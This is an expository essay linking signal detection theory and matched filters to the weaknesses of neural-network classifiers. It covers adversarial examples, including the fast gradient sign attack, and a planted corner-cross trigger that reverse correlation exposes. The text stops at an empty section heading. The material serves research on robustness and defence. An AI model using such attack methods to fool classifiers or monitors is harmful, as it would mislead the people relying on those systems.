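# Detection theory and the exploitability of learned feature detectors

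## Detecting a known signal in noise

Detection theory is the mathematics of deciding whether a signal is present in noisy data. The standard example is radar. A radar sends out a pulse, and if the pulse hits an aircraft, a faint copy returns, mixed with noise from the receiver's electronics. The theory gives the best rule for deciding whether the echo is present, and that rule's error rate. *The ubiquitous matched filter* (Kay and Rangaswamy, 2012) lists later uses ranging from finding blood vessels in images of the retina to designing cell phones.

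A trained classifier does the same kind of task. It assigns each input a score and reports a detection when the score exceeds a threshold. Such classifiers have two well-known weaknesses. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can flip their output, and they often respond to something that merely tends to accompany the target. Working out how far detection theory explains these weaknesses requires some formal background.

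The theory of detecting a known signal in noise dates from the Second World War. In 1943 Dwight North, at RCA Laboratories, worked out which filter best picks a weak pulse of known shape out of noise. Blake explains in *Preface to North paper* (1963) that North's study came out as a classified report and did not appear in a readily available publication for twenty years. John Van Vleck and David Middleton reached the same result independently, and Mermoz, in *Matched Filtering and Optimal Use of an Antenna* (1966), credits them with the name "matched filter". By the early 1950s engineers were applying the idea to communications. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), Turin recalled a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that sent teletype messages on a carrier made of noise and judged its designs by how hard the signals were to tell from noise. So the people who built this theory had an opponent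 in mind almost from the start, although the basic theorems do not include one.

### Two hypotheses and a threshold

Write the data as a vector x of N numbers, for instance successive voltages from an antenna or the pixels of an image. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Signal Detection*, set the problem up as a choice between two hypotheses. Under H₀ the data are noise v alone. Under H₁ they are noise plus a template μ, the known pattern of the signal:

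H₀: x = v

H₁: x = μ + v

A detector computes a score from x and reports "present" when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a report of "present" when there is only noise, and a miss is a failure to report a real signal. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Machine learning has its own terms for these quantities. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Neyman-Pearson testing. Signal detection* (2018) gives "recall" as another name for the detection rate, the share of real signals that the detector reports.

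Any detector, however complicated inside, splits the possible inputs into two sets. The set that it reports as "present" is its acceptance region. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the best such region in 1933. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probability densities of the input under H₀ and H₁. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

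The likelihood ratio Λ(x) measures how much more probable the data x are with the signal than without it. Suppose a detector reports "present" when Λ(x) exceeds a constant η, with η set so that the false-alarm rate equals the highest rate that can be tolerated. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector that stays within that limit has a higher detection rate.

Adding a small patch of inputs to the acceptance region increases false alarms in proportion to p₀ and detections in proportion to p₁. To get the most detections within a fixed limit on false alarms, one should add the patches with the highest ratio of detections to false alarms first and stop at the limit, which amounts to setting a threshold on Λ. The argument requires p₀ and p₁, but it doesn't require Gaussian noise or a linear score.

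### The matched filter in white noise

Noise is white when it is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. Suppose it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Then p₀ falls off with the squared distance of x from zero, p₁ falls off with its squared distance from μ, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log Λ(x) = (‖x‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ² = (μᵀx − ½‖μ‖²) / σ²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of x, and μᵀx is the sum μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + … over all coordinates. Λ depends on the data only through μᵀx, so a threshold on Λ amounts to a threshold on μᵀx. The best detector, called the matched filter, multiplies each coordinate of the input by the matching coordinate of the template and adds the products, so its weight vector is the template itself.

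The word "filter" comes from work on signals that arrive over time. The arrival time of a radar echo is unknown, so the receiver slides the template along the incoming data and checks for a peak.

Oppenheim and Verghese also reach the matched filter by a second route, which starts from the signal-to-noise ratio. Take any weight vector w and the score wᵀx. Adding the signal moves the mean score by wᵀμ, while the noise gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. The distance between the two mean scores, in standard deviations of the score, is the separation, written d′:

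d′ = wᵀμ / (σ‖w‖)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives wᵀμ ≤ ‖w‖‖μ‖, with equality only when w points along μ. So the template is again the best choice, and the best separation is d′ = ‖μ‖/σ. This argument holds for white noise of any distribution, but it only shows that the template maximizes the signal-to-noise ratio. Oppenheim and Verghese point out that when the noise is not Gaussian, the largest signal-to-noise ratio need not give the fewest errors.

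For Gaussian noise, d′ determines the detection rate at any given false-alarm rate. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution below t. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean noise score, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−z) and the detection rate is Φ(d′ − z).

A small example shows the numbers at work. Take the template μ = (1, −1, 1, 1) and white noise with σ = 1. The score is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄. With noise alone it has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and with the signal it has mean 4 and the same standard deviation, so d′ = 2. An input such as (0.4, −1.6, 1.9, 0.1) scores exactly 4. Whether that counts as a detection depends on the threshold:

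| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4.65 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 6.6 | 0.05% | 90% |

The threshold of 2.0 minimizes errors when half of all inputs contain the signal. The threshold of 6.6 minimizes them when only one input in a hundred contains it, but at that setting the detector misses nine signals in ten and makes only slightly fewer errors than one that never reports a signal. No other decision rule would do better, because d′ = 2 already reflects all the evidence in the data. Doubling the signal's amplitude raises d′ to 4, which lets a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate find 95% of the signals.

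Repeating the original pattern four times at its original strength also brings d′ to 4, because weak evidence from each coordinate adds up. In white noise, the template affects d′ only through its total energy ‖μ‖², so (2, 0, 0, 0) would give the same error rates as (1, −1, 1, 1).

### Coloured noise and whitening

Noise is coloured when some coordinates are noisier than others or when the noise in different coordinates is correlated. Its covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off the diagonal. North's result covered white noise, and Zadeh and Ragazzini (1952) were among those who extended it to coloured noise.

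One way to handle coloured noise is to turn it into white noise first. Iowa State University's *Coherent Detection*, a set of lecture notes, does this by factoring the inverse covariance as Σ⁻¹ = DᵀD and multiplying the data by D. In the transformed data Dx, the noise is white with unit variance. Engineers call this step whitening. It changes the template as well, from μ to Dμ, and the problem is now the old one, with the old solution. The score is

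(Dμ)ᵀ(Dx) = μᵀDᵀDx = μᵀΣ⁻¹x

In terms of the original data, then, the weight vector is

w = Σ⁻¹μ

and the separation is d′ = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). Maximising the signal-to-noise ratio (wᵀμ)²/(wᵀΣw) directly leads to the same weights, as Liu, Liu and colleagues show in *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* (2021), a survey of radar detection. The weight vector equals the template, up to scale, for every template only when the noise is white. Otherwise the detector turns its weight away from noisy directions and towards quiet ones.

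When noise is correlated, detection depends on the signal's direction as well as its strength. Iowa State University works through a case with two coordinates whose noise has equal variance σ² and correlation ρ. Suppose σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so that the noise mostly makes the two coordinates rise and fall together. A signal that pushes both coordinates the same way looks just like this noise. A signal that pushes them in opposite directions is easier to detect, because subtracting one coordinate from the other cancels most of the noise. For a signal with ‖μ‖ = 1, the separation is about 0.73 when it pushes the coordinates the same way and about 3.2 when it pushes them in opposite directions. If half the inputs contain the signal, the best detector errs on about 36% of inputs in the first case and 6% in the second.

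### Two classes

A classifier usually has to tell one kind of input from another, rather than detect whether a signal is present. The simplest model has two equally common classes, whose inputs are Gaussian with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The "noise" here is the natural variation within a class.

By symmetry the best detector computes w = Σ⁻¹μ and goes by the sign of wᵀx. For an input from the positive class, the score has mean μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Its variance is wᵀΣw, which also comes to μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. An error occurs when the score falls below zero, which lies √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) standard deviations below the mean. The error rate is therefore

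Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

The error rate is the same for the negative class. The class means are 2μ apart, so d′ is 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and the error rate is Φ(−d′/2). For any other weight vector w with wᵀμ > 0, the error rate is Φ(−wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw)), which is never smaller. By the likelihood-ratio argument, no curved boundary has a lower error rate either.

Placing the classes at +μ and −μ doubles the distance between them compared with sending either a pulse or nothing. Oppenheim and Verghese simulated 10,000 bits in heavy noise. A matched filter reduced the error rate from 48% to 38% when bits were sent as a pulse or no pulse, and from 46% to 25% when they were sent as a positive or negative pulse.

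The formula can give the most weight to a coordinate where the class averages differ only slightly, if the noise there is small enough. Let μ = (1, 0.1), and let the noise be uncorrelated, with standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second. The class averages differ more in the first coordinate, but the second is better evidence because its shift is larger relative to its noise. The optimal weights are Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 40), and the error rate is Φ(−√5), or 1.3%. A detector that used the template itself as its weight vector would err 16% of the time.

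### What the optimality depends on

These results are exact, but they hold only under conditions that the algebra takes for granted.

The template must be known, which is reasonable in radar because the engineer designs the pulse. Woodward, in *Theory of Radar Information*, treats the transmitted waveform as known to the observer beforehand, so all the information lies in the delay of the echo. Mermoz allows the echo to differ from the model in strength and timing, and suggests a separate model for each possible Doppler shift (the change in frequency that a moving target causes). The theorem gives no guarantee when the echo varies in less simple ways.

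The optimal detector also requires knowing the statistics of the noise. Liu and colleagues say this assumption usually fails in practice, because a radar works in a changing environment. Engineers estimate Σ from data recorded near the place they are testing, so the detector is only approximately optimal. If the standard deviation of the noise in the four-coordinate example is twice what the model assumes and the threshold stays at 4.65, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 12%.

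The best detector depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its covariance. Iowa State University derives the best detector for Laplacian noise, which occasionally produces very large values. This detector clips each coordinate before adding, so it is no longer a plain weighted sum, and one extreme value cannot dominate the score. Mermoz thinks the Gaussian formula still works fairly well in radar and sonar, because narrow-band filtering tends to make noise more Gaussian. There is no obvious reason to extend that argument to the pixels of a photograph.

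The remaining condition, implicit in the derivations, is that the noise must not react to the detector. In every formula above, p₀ and p₁ are fixed before the engineer chooses the weights. Even a jammer meets this condition if it stays in one place. Mermoz describes how two antenna elements can cancel interference from one steady direction by delaying one output and subtracting it from the other. Mathematically, this interference is coloured noise with a Σ that makes it easy to cancel. But if an opponent studies the detector before choosing what to add to the input, p₀ is no longer fixed and the lemma no longer applies. Statisticians have built tests for this harder problem that guard against the worst disturbance within stated limits, but the matched filter is not one of them.

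### Detectors that learn their templates

A neural network is a detector whose weights come from training examples instead of a designer's knowledge of the signal. In *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe image-recognition networks as banks of matched filters. Whether or not that description is accurate, learned detectors fail in two ways that relate to the conditions above.

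An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, using knowledge of the classifier, so that the classifier gets it wrong while people still see the original class. For example, shifting every pixel in a photograph of a dog by an invisible amount might make the classifier label it a ship. Random noise of the same size would usually not change the label.

A spurious feature is a property of the input that a detector relies on but that is not part of what it is meant to find. Suppose that most of the scans with tumours in a training set came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner. A detector trained on those scans may learn to rely on the mark. It will then look accurate on further scans from the same sources but fail at a hospital with a different scanner, even if nobody attacks it.

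The size of a disturbance δ is commonly measured by its ℓ2 norm, which is its ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), or by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Two disturbances with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ∞ norms. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01. Turning a single pixel from black to white also gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is 1, a hundred times larger. A small limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows every pixel to change, but only faintly, whereas a limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the total energy of the disturbance, however it is spread across the pixels.

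Two failures of learned detectors plausibly result from breaking the assumptions behind the matched filter. Someone who computes a disturbance from the detector's own weights breaks the assumption that noise does not react to the detector. In the hospital example, the training data put the scanner's mark into the learned template. However, a loose analogy would fit almost any failure, and no established school of thought defends the whole account. Detection theory does make quantitative claims about how large a disturbance has to be and which features a detector should weight, and researchers have measured both in real networks. This makes it possible to ask fairly precisely which failures follow from breaking the matched filter's assumptions and which have some other cause.

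## In what sense a neural network is a bank of matched filters

The matched filter formulas apply to a neural network only as far as the network computes what a matched filter computes. Some one-layer networks do this exactly. Many deeper networks do it in the neighbourhood of each input, but their effective weights change from one neighbourhood to the next and may not be the best ones.

The comparison is most literal for convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image and computes an inner product at each position, much as a radar receiver slides its template along the incoming data. Li and colleagues treat each kernel as a matched filter. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a one-layer network whose ten kernels were the average images of the ten digits. It classified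 57% of the test images correctly without training. The main errors involved the digit 8, whose average image overlaps with those of other digits. Training from these kernels raised the accuracy to 90%, but training from random kernels reached 89%. The experiment therefore shows that a set of matched filters is a network of this kind, but not that training produces matched filters. *Widely Linear Matched Filter* (2024) extends the comparison to networks that compute with complex numbers.

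### A template bank written as a network

A detector often has to look for many possible signals at once. The usual method is to keep a bank of templates s₁, …, s_k, all scaled to length 1, and report "present" when the largest score reaches a threshold τ:

maxᵢ sᵢᵀx ≥ τ

Yan, Avagyan and colleagues pointed out in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) that this rule is already a neural network. Its single layer has no constant terms, and the rows of its weight matrix are the templates. A pooling step then takes the largest output. The weights come directly from the templates, so the network needs no training.

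They also built a deeper version from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(t, 0) for an input t. Since

max(a, b) = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b),

three units can find the larger of two numbers. A knockout tournament of such units finds the largest of k scores in about log₂k layers. Both networks start out with exactly the same score as the template bank, and both can then train on data, as Yan and colleagues did with gravitational-wave recordings.

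Training can help because taking the maximum isn't the best rule, even in white Gaussian noise. If signal i occurs with probability pᵢ, the likelihood ratio is a weighted average over the signals:

Λ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ exp((sᵢᵀx − ½) / σ²)

Suppose that the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely and σ = 1. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a largest score of 1, so the template bank gives the same result for both. But the likelihood ratio Λ is 1.65 for (1, 1), which favours a signal, and 0.94 for (1, −1), which favours noise.

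Yan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a free choice among all possible functions, minimising a standard training loss gives a score that always rises with the likelihood ratio Λ. Such a score gives the same decisions as the Neyman–Pearson test. The theorem does not establish how much data a real network needs or whether its training procedure finds the minimum. The target of training in the theorem is also the likelihood ratio in general, and the matched filter is only a special case.

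### What a convex noise region rules out

The template bank classifies an input as noise only if every score is below τ. Each of these conditions puts the input on one side of a flat boundary, so the set of "noise" inputs is convex however many templates there are, meaning that if it contains two points, it contains the whole straight line between them. Yan and colleagues note that this remains true of their one-layer network whatever weights it learns.

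If the noise is white and Gaussian, the best noise region is convex too, so the restriction does no harm. For other kinds of noise it can rule out the best detector. Take a single coordinate, a signal of size 1, and noise with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), which produces very large values far more often than Gaussian noise does. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = (1 + x²) / (1 + (x − 1)²)

With a threshold of 2 on Λ, the optimal test reports "present" only when x lies between 1 and 3. At x = 10 the ratio is only 1.23, because a value that large must be almost entirely noise whether or not the signal is there. The optimal noise region therefore has two pieces, one below 1 and one above 3. A detector with a convex noise region can't reproduce this, because if it classifies 0 and 10 as noise, it must also classify 2 as noise. The original template bank, with its positive threshold, also accepts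 every louder copy of any input it accepts. The deeper network of Yan and colleagues does not have the restriction, since training can change the units that compute the maximum.

### Templates that depend on the input

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, extended the comparison to deep networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is settled which units are on, every remaining step is a weighted sum plus a constant, and so is the network as a whole. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides. Inside such a region, the score for class c is

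z_c(x) = a_c(x)ᵀx + b_c(x)

where a_c(x) and b_c(x) stay constant until x crosses into another region. For a plain ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, the vector a_c(x) is row c of

A(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁

Each D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Balestriero and Baraniuk call a_c(x) a signal-dependent template, but "local weight vector" is more accurate because a_c(x) need not resemble any signal.

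A network with two hidden units shows how the template changes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ + 2h₂

| Units on | Local template | Constant | Example input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| h₂ | (2, −2) | −2 | (0, −2) | 2 |
| both | (3, −1) | −2 | (3, 1) | 6 |

A small increase in x₂ raises the score at the input (1, 1) but lowers it at (3, 1). No single template describes both responses, although each row of the table is an ordinary linear detector.

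The noise region here is still convex. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that whenever all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, the scores are convex functions of the input, which makes the noise region convex. Changing the score to h₁ − 2h₂ breaks this condition. With a threshold of 0.5, the new detector accepts (1, 0), which scores 1. It rejects (0, 0) and (2, 0), which score 0, so one negative weight in the second layer is enough to let it reject an input for being too strong.

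Inside a region, a_c(x) is also the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so a small change δ that stays in the region changes the score by exactly a_c(x)ᵀδ, as in a matched filter. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient with the same software that trains the network. For aimed disturbances, this linear response is the most important similarity between the network and a matched filter, and it requires no assumption about noise.

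The formula is an algebraic identity, however, and holds even for a network with random weights, so it can't show that the local templates are good ones. The output also depends on b_c(x), which varies between regions as the templates do. In a matched filter, the corresponding constant is fixed in advance and carries no information about the input. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the influence of b_c(x) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained without constant terms or batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) classified 76% of test images correctly from its templates alone. One trained with both reached 80.6%, but only 34.6% when they removed b_c(x) from its scores.

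The local template may not represent the class. Balestriero and Baraniuk analysed an idealised network that can choose a separate template for every training image, with a cap on the templates' total size. They found that the best template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image, and the best template for every other class is a negative multiple of it. For vectors of fixed length, the inner product is largest when they point in the same direction, so this network would get high scores by copying its inputs. On MNIST, the larger of two real networks came closer to the predicted pattern.

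### How far a local template reaches

The usefulness of a local template depends on the size of its region. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) reviewed evidence that even modest networks have an enormous number of regions, and that training moves them. At the point where engineers would normally stop training, a small digit classifier had small regions and large gradients near its training images. After about 37 times as much training, the plotted part of the input space contained half as many regions, mostly along the decision boundary. The regions around the images had grown, and the gradients there had shrunk.

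*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same migration, together with rising resistance to adversarial examples, in several image classifiers and two small language models. It attributes this to a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Setting the four largest to zero in a small image model brought more region boundaries close to the data and cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random values changed little. But zeroing the largest values also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so the intervention did more than shrink the regions. Later measurements of how sharply decision boundaries curve test more directly how far the linear picture holds.

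Transformers, the design behind current language models, fit this account less well because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze factors in these products at their values for one input and obtained a linear map that reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The method worked for several model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but each map holds only at that exact input, not at nearby ones.

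In a ReLU network, the weights that reproduce the score and the gradient that predicts the effect of small changes are the same vector. In a transformer they differ, and an attacker needs the gradient. The function f(x) = x² shows why. Freezing one factor at x = 3 gives 3x, which has the correct value of 9 at that point. At x = 3.1, the frozen version gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts 9.6.

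*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that the gradient matrices of layers in the language model Gemma-2-2B have similar dominant directions from one input to another. But these are directions in a layer's output, so a layer could keep them while responding to different input patterns.

### Recovering a template from noise

An experimenter can estimate a detector's weights without access to them by feeding it noise. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces this method, reverse correlation, to Ahumada's studies of human perception. The experimenter presents many noise patterns, averages those that lead to one response, and subtracts the average of those that lead to the other. The result is called a classification image.

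When the noise is white and Gaussian, subtracting the average of the noise patterns that fail a linear detector's threshold from the average of those that pass gives a multiple of the detector's weight vector. This works because the response depends only on the part of the noise that lies along the weight vector, and everything at right angles to it averages to zero in both groups. With weights (1, −1, 1, 1), σ = 1 and a threshold of 2, the noise patterns that pass average about (0.76, −0.76, 0.76, 0.76), and those that fail average about (−0.14, 0.14, −0.14, −0.14). The difference is about 0.91 times the weight vector. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* relies on the same proportionality in experiments with human observers.

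A nonlinear detector has no single weight vector to recover, so with white Gaussian noise the method estimates the average of the detector's local gradients over noise images. Because these images look nothing like photographs, the average may differ greatly from the local template at a real input.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. People could recognise most of the resulting classification images as digits. But when the images were used as templates, choosing the digit whose image had the largest inner product with the input gave only 25.8% accuracy, against 10% by chance. The classification images from a CIFAR-10 network didn't resemble their classes, and gave 23.7% accuracy as templates.

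In their results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, classification images that did not look like digits still reached 47.6%. The classifier's actual weights, used in the same way, reached 83.8%. The method therefore lost a lot of information even where a fixed set of weights existed, and a recognisable image was no sign of a better template. The method must account for some of the network's low score, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

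Reverse correlation did better at finding a planted feature. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the corner of half the training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1. The trained network performed almost perfectly on clean digits, but its classification images highlighted the corner where the cross had been. A mark in a fixed position probably survives averaging because it has a similar effect in many regions.

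Later studies use probes closer to the real data. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* adds noise to a gender-neutral face to study how a face network judges gender. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* restricts the noise to combinations of the main ways the recordings vary, and uses 9,800 to 20,000 probes per classifier.

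### Whether training reaches the optimum

The form of a matched filter is neither sufficient for optimal detection nor necessary for near-optimal detection. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, trained detectors to find a known pattern in simulated camera images whose only noise came from the random arrival of photons. Because they knew the signal and the noise statistics, they could compare the detectors with the likelihood-ratio test. They measured sensitivity by the faintest pattern that still gave a separation d′ of 1.5.

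ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, fell 3% short of the optimum on striped patterns and 6% short on faces. A linear classifier fell 63% short on the stripes. A linear detector could have matched the optimum exactly, because for photon noise the log likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the photon counts, but training didn't find the right weights. ResNet-18 did worse on irregular textures, where it was no better than the linear classifier and the optimal test was about three times as sensitive.

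Reith and Wandell could generate 300,000 training images per task from noise whose distribution they had chosen. In photographs, by contrast, Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that variation comes from rotated objects, changing light and things that block the view, and that Gaussian noise describes this variation poorly. Nobody can write down p₀ and p₁ for the photographs in CIFAR-10, so a classifier trained on them cannot be measured against a likelihood-ratio test.

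## Why a small aimed disturbance outweighs large random noise

Within one linear region of a network, a disturbance δ changes the score by wᵀδ, where w is the local weight vector. The size of this change depends heavily on the direction of δ.

If the weight vector w has length 1, a disturbance of length r along w changes the score by r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other disturbance of that length changes it more. When the input has n coordinates, a disturbance of the same length in a random direction divides its energy r² evenly, on average, among n perpendicular directions, only one of which is w. The mean square change in the score is therefore r²/n, so the typical change is r/√n, and the aimed disturbance has √n times that effect.

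A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and the gain √n is about 55. Fewer than one random disturbance in ten million moves the score at least a tenth as far as an aimed one of the same length. A jammer that knows a radio receiver's weights has the same kind of advantage.

If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the most effective disturbance adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Changing every coordinate by ε with random signs typically changes the score by only ε‖w‖. For the weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.5, the aimed change is 2 and the typical random change is 1.

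The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖ is √n when all the weights are equally large and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a detector that spreads its weight over many coordinates therefore gives an attacker a larger gain than one that relies on a few.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, were the first to use this argument to explain the weakness of neural networks. They argued that the networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. For n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, the best disturbance under an ℓ∞ limit of ε changes the score by εmn. With ε fixed, this change grows in proportion to n, so many invisible changes to the inputs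 can add up to a large change in the score.

This led them to a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. Let J be the loss that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input and adds

δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the worst disturbance within the limit for a linear classifier with two classes, but for a network that holds only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole step.

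On MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are originally black or white. A much larger network changed its output on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, when each pixel was changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

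Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation. It is good evidence that the gradient remains a useful guide over the length of the step, but weaker evidence that the √n gain is what makes networks fragile. The gain compares two disturbances, and fragility also depends on how far the input lies from the boundary.

### A large gain with a distant boundary

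A matched filter for two classes with means +μ and −μ in white noise has its boundary midway between the means. A typical input from the positive class lies at a distance of ‖μ‖ from this boundary, so an aimed disturbance needs a length of about ‖μ‖ to flip the decision. The shortest such disturbance is −μ, which moves the class mean to the midpoint, where the evidence favours neither class. The matched filter has the full √n gain, yet no other detector would do better against a disturbance in that direction.

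Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the objection in general form in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. As the number of coordinates grows, the change wᵀδ grows, but so does the score wᵀx that it has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, their ratio wᵀδ/wᵀx stays constant.

They tested this by training linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A linear support vector machine is a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between its boundary and the training examples. They trained one on digits at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of digits. Fooling them on 99% of digits took a disturbance of length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see in the larger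 images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and must turn it the other colour to get a confident wrong answer. The gain √n is 100 here, but the only disturbance that works is one people would also see as a change of class.

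Shi and Ding (2019) point out in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* that a matched filter is already accurate when ‖μ‖/σ is a small number such as 3, whatever the number of coordinates n. Its error rate is then 0.13%, but a disturbance of length 3σ is enough to flip a typical input. The length of the noise is about σ√n, which is 55σ for n = 3,072, so the disturbance is only about a twentieth as long as the noise. For the filter to withstand disturbances whose length is a fixed fraction of the noise's, ‖μ‖/σ would have to grow in proportion to √n.

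The dispute depends on whether the signal gets stronger as coordinates are added. If it does, the aimed disturbance needed to flip the decision must grow too. This happens with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, because each added pixel repeats the signal of its neighbours. If the signal keeps a fixed strength while the noise spreads over more and more coordinates, the disturbance needed becomes tiny compared with the noise.

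Ordinary error rates don't show which case applies to photographs. If each of 3,072 coordinates carried a signal of 0.3σ in white noise, ‖μ‖ would be 16.6σ, and a matched filter would err less than once in 10⁶⁰ inputs. Real classifiers err far more often, but photographs within a class do not vary like white noise, so the classifiers' errors may come from a few kinds of variation that depend little on the number of pixels.

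### Disturbances that leave the signal alone

A disturbance that moves the input along the signal direction changes what the detector is meant to measure, even if the disturbance is short compared with the noise. Shi and Ding therefore propose a stricter definition, the strong adversarial example, which limits the part of the disturbance along μ separately from its total length. Unlike a filter whose weights point slightly the wrong way, a perfect matched filter resists these examples well, because it ignores every part of a disturbance that is at right angles to μ.

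Their formula shows how strongly the success of an attack depends on the direction of the weight vector. In an example with 361 coordinates, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 4, the attacker can add a disturbance of length up to 5.7, about 30% of the typical noise length, with at most 1.2 of it along the signal. The combined rate of errors and successful attacks is 0.3% for the perfect filter and 23% for one whose weight vector is off by 20°. Without an attack, the tilted filter's error rate is still below 0.01%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the tilt.

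In simulations where the signal was in a single coordinate, Shi and Ding largely repaired a trained support vector machine by keeping its ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero. When they spread the same signal evenly over all the coordinates, the repair failed. So this repair requires the designer to know something about the signal that training did not find.

Tanay and Griffin reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the white-noise template, which is the difference between the class averages. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

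On the 3s and 7s, they varied regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training examples too closely. With a strong penalty, the angle was about 4° and the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With a weak penalty, the angle reached 83°, the weights looked like random noise, and the classifier made more errors on new digits.

Replacing 5% of the training images with pure noise produced the same effect in the black-and-white task. A linear support vector machine that fitted every one of these images had adversarial examples that were barely visible and looked meaningless, much like those of deep networks. Overfitting is therefore one cause of tilt, but it can't be the only one, because in coloured noise even the most accurate detector is tilted towards directions with little noise, where it can pick up faint features.

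### The same photographs at different sizes

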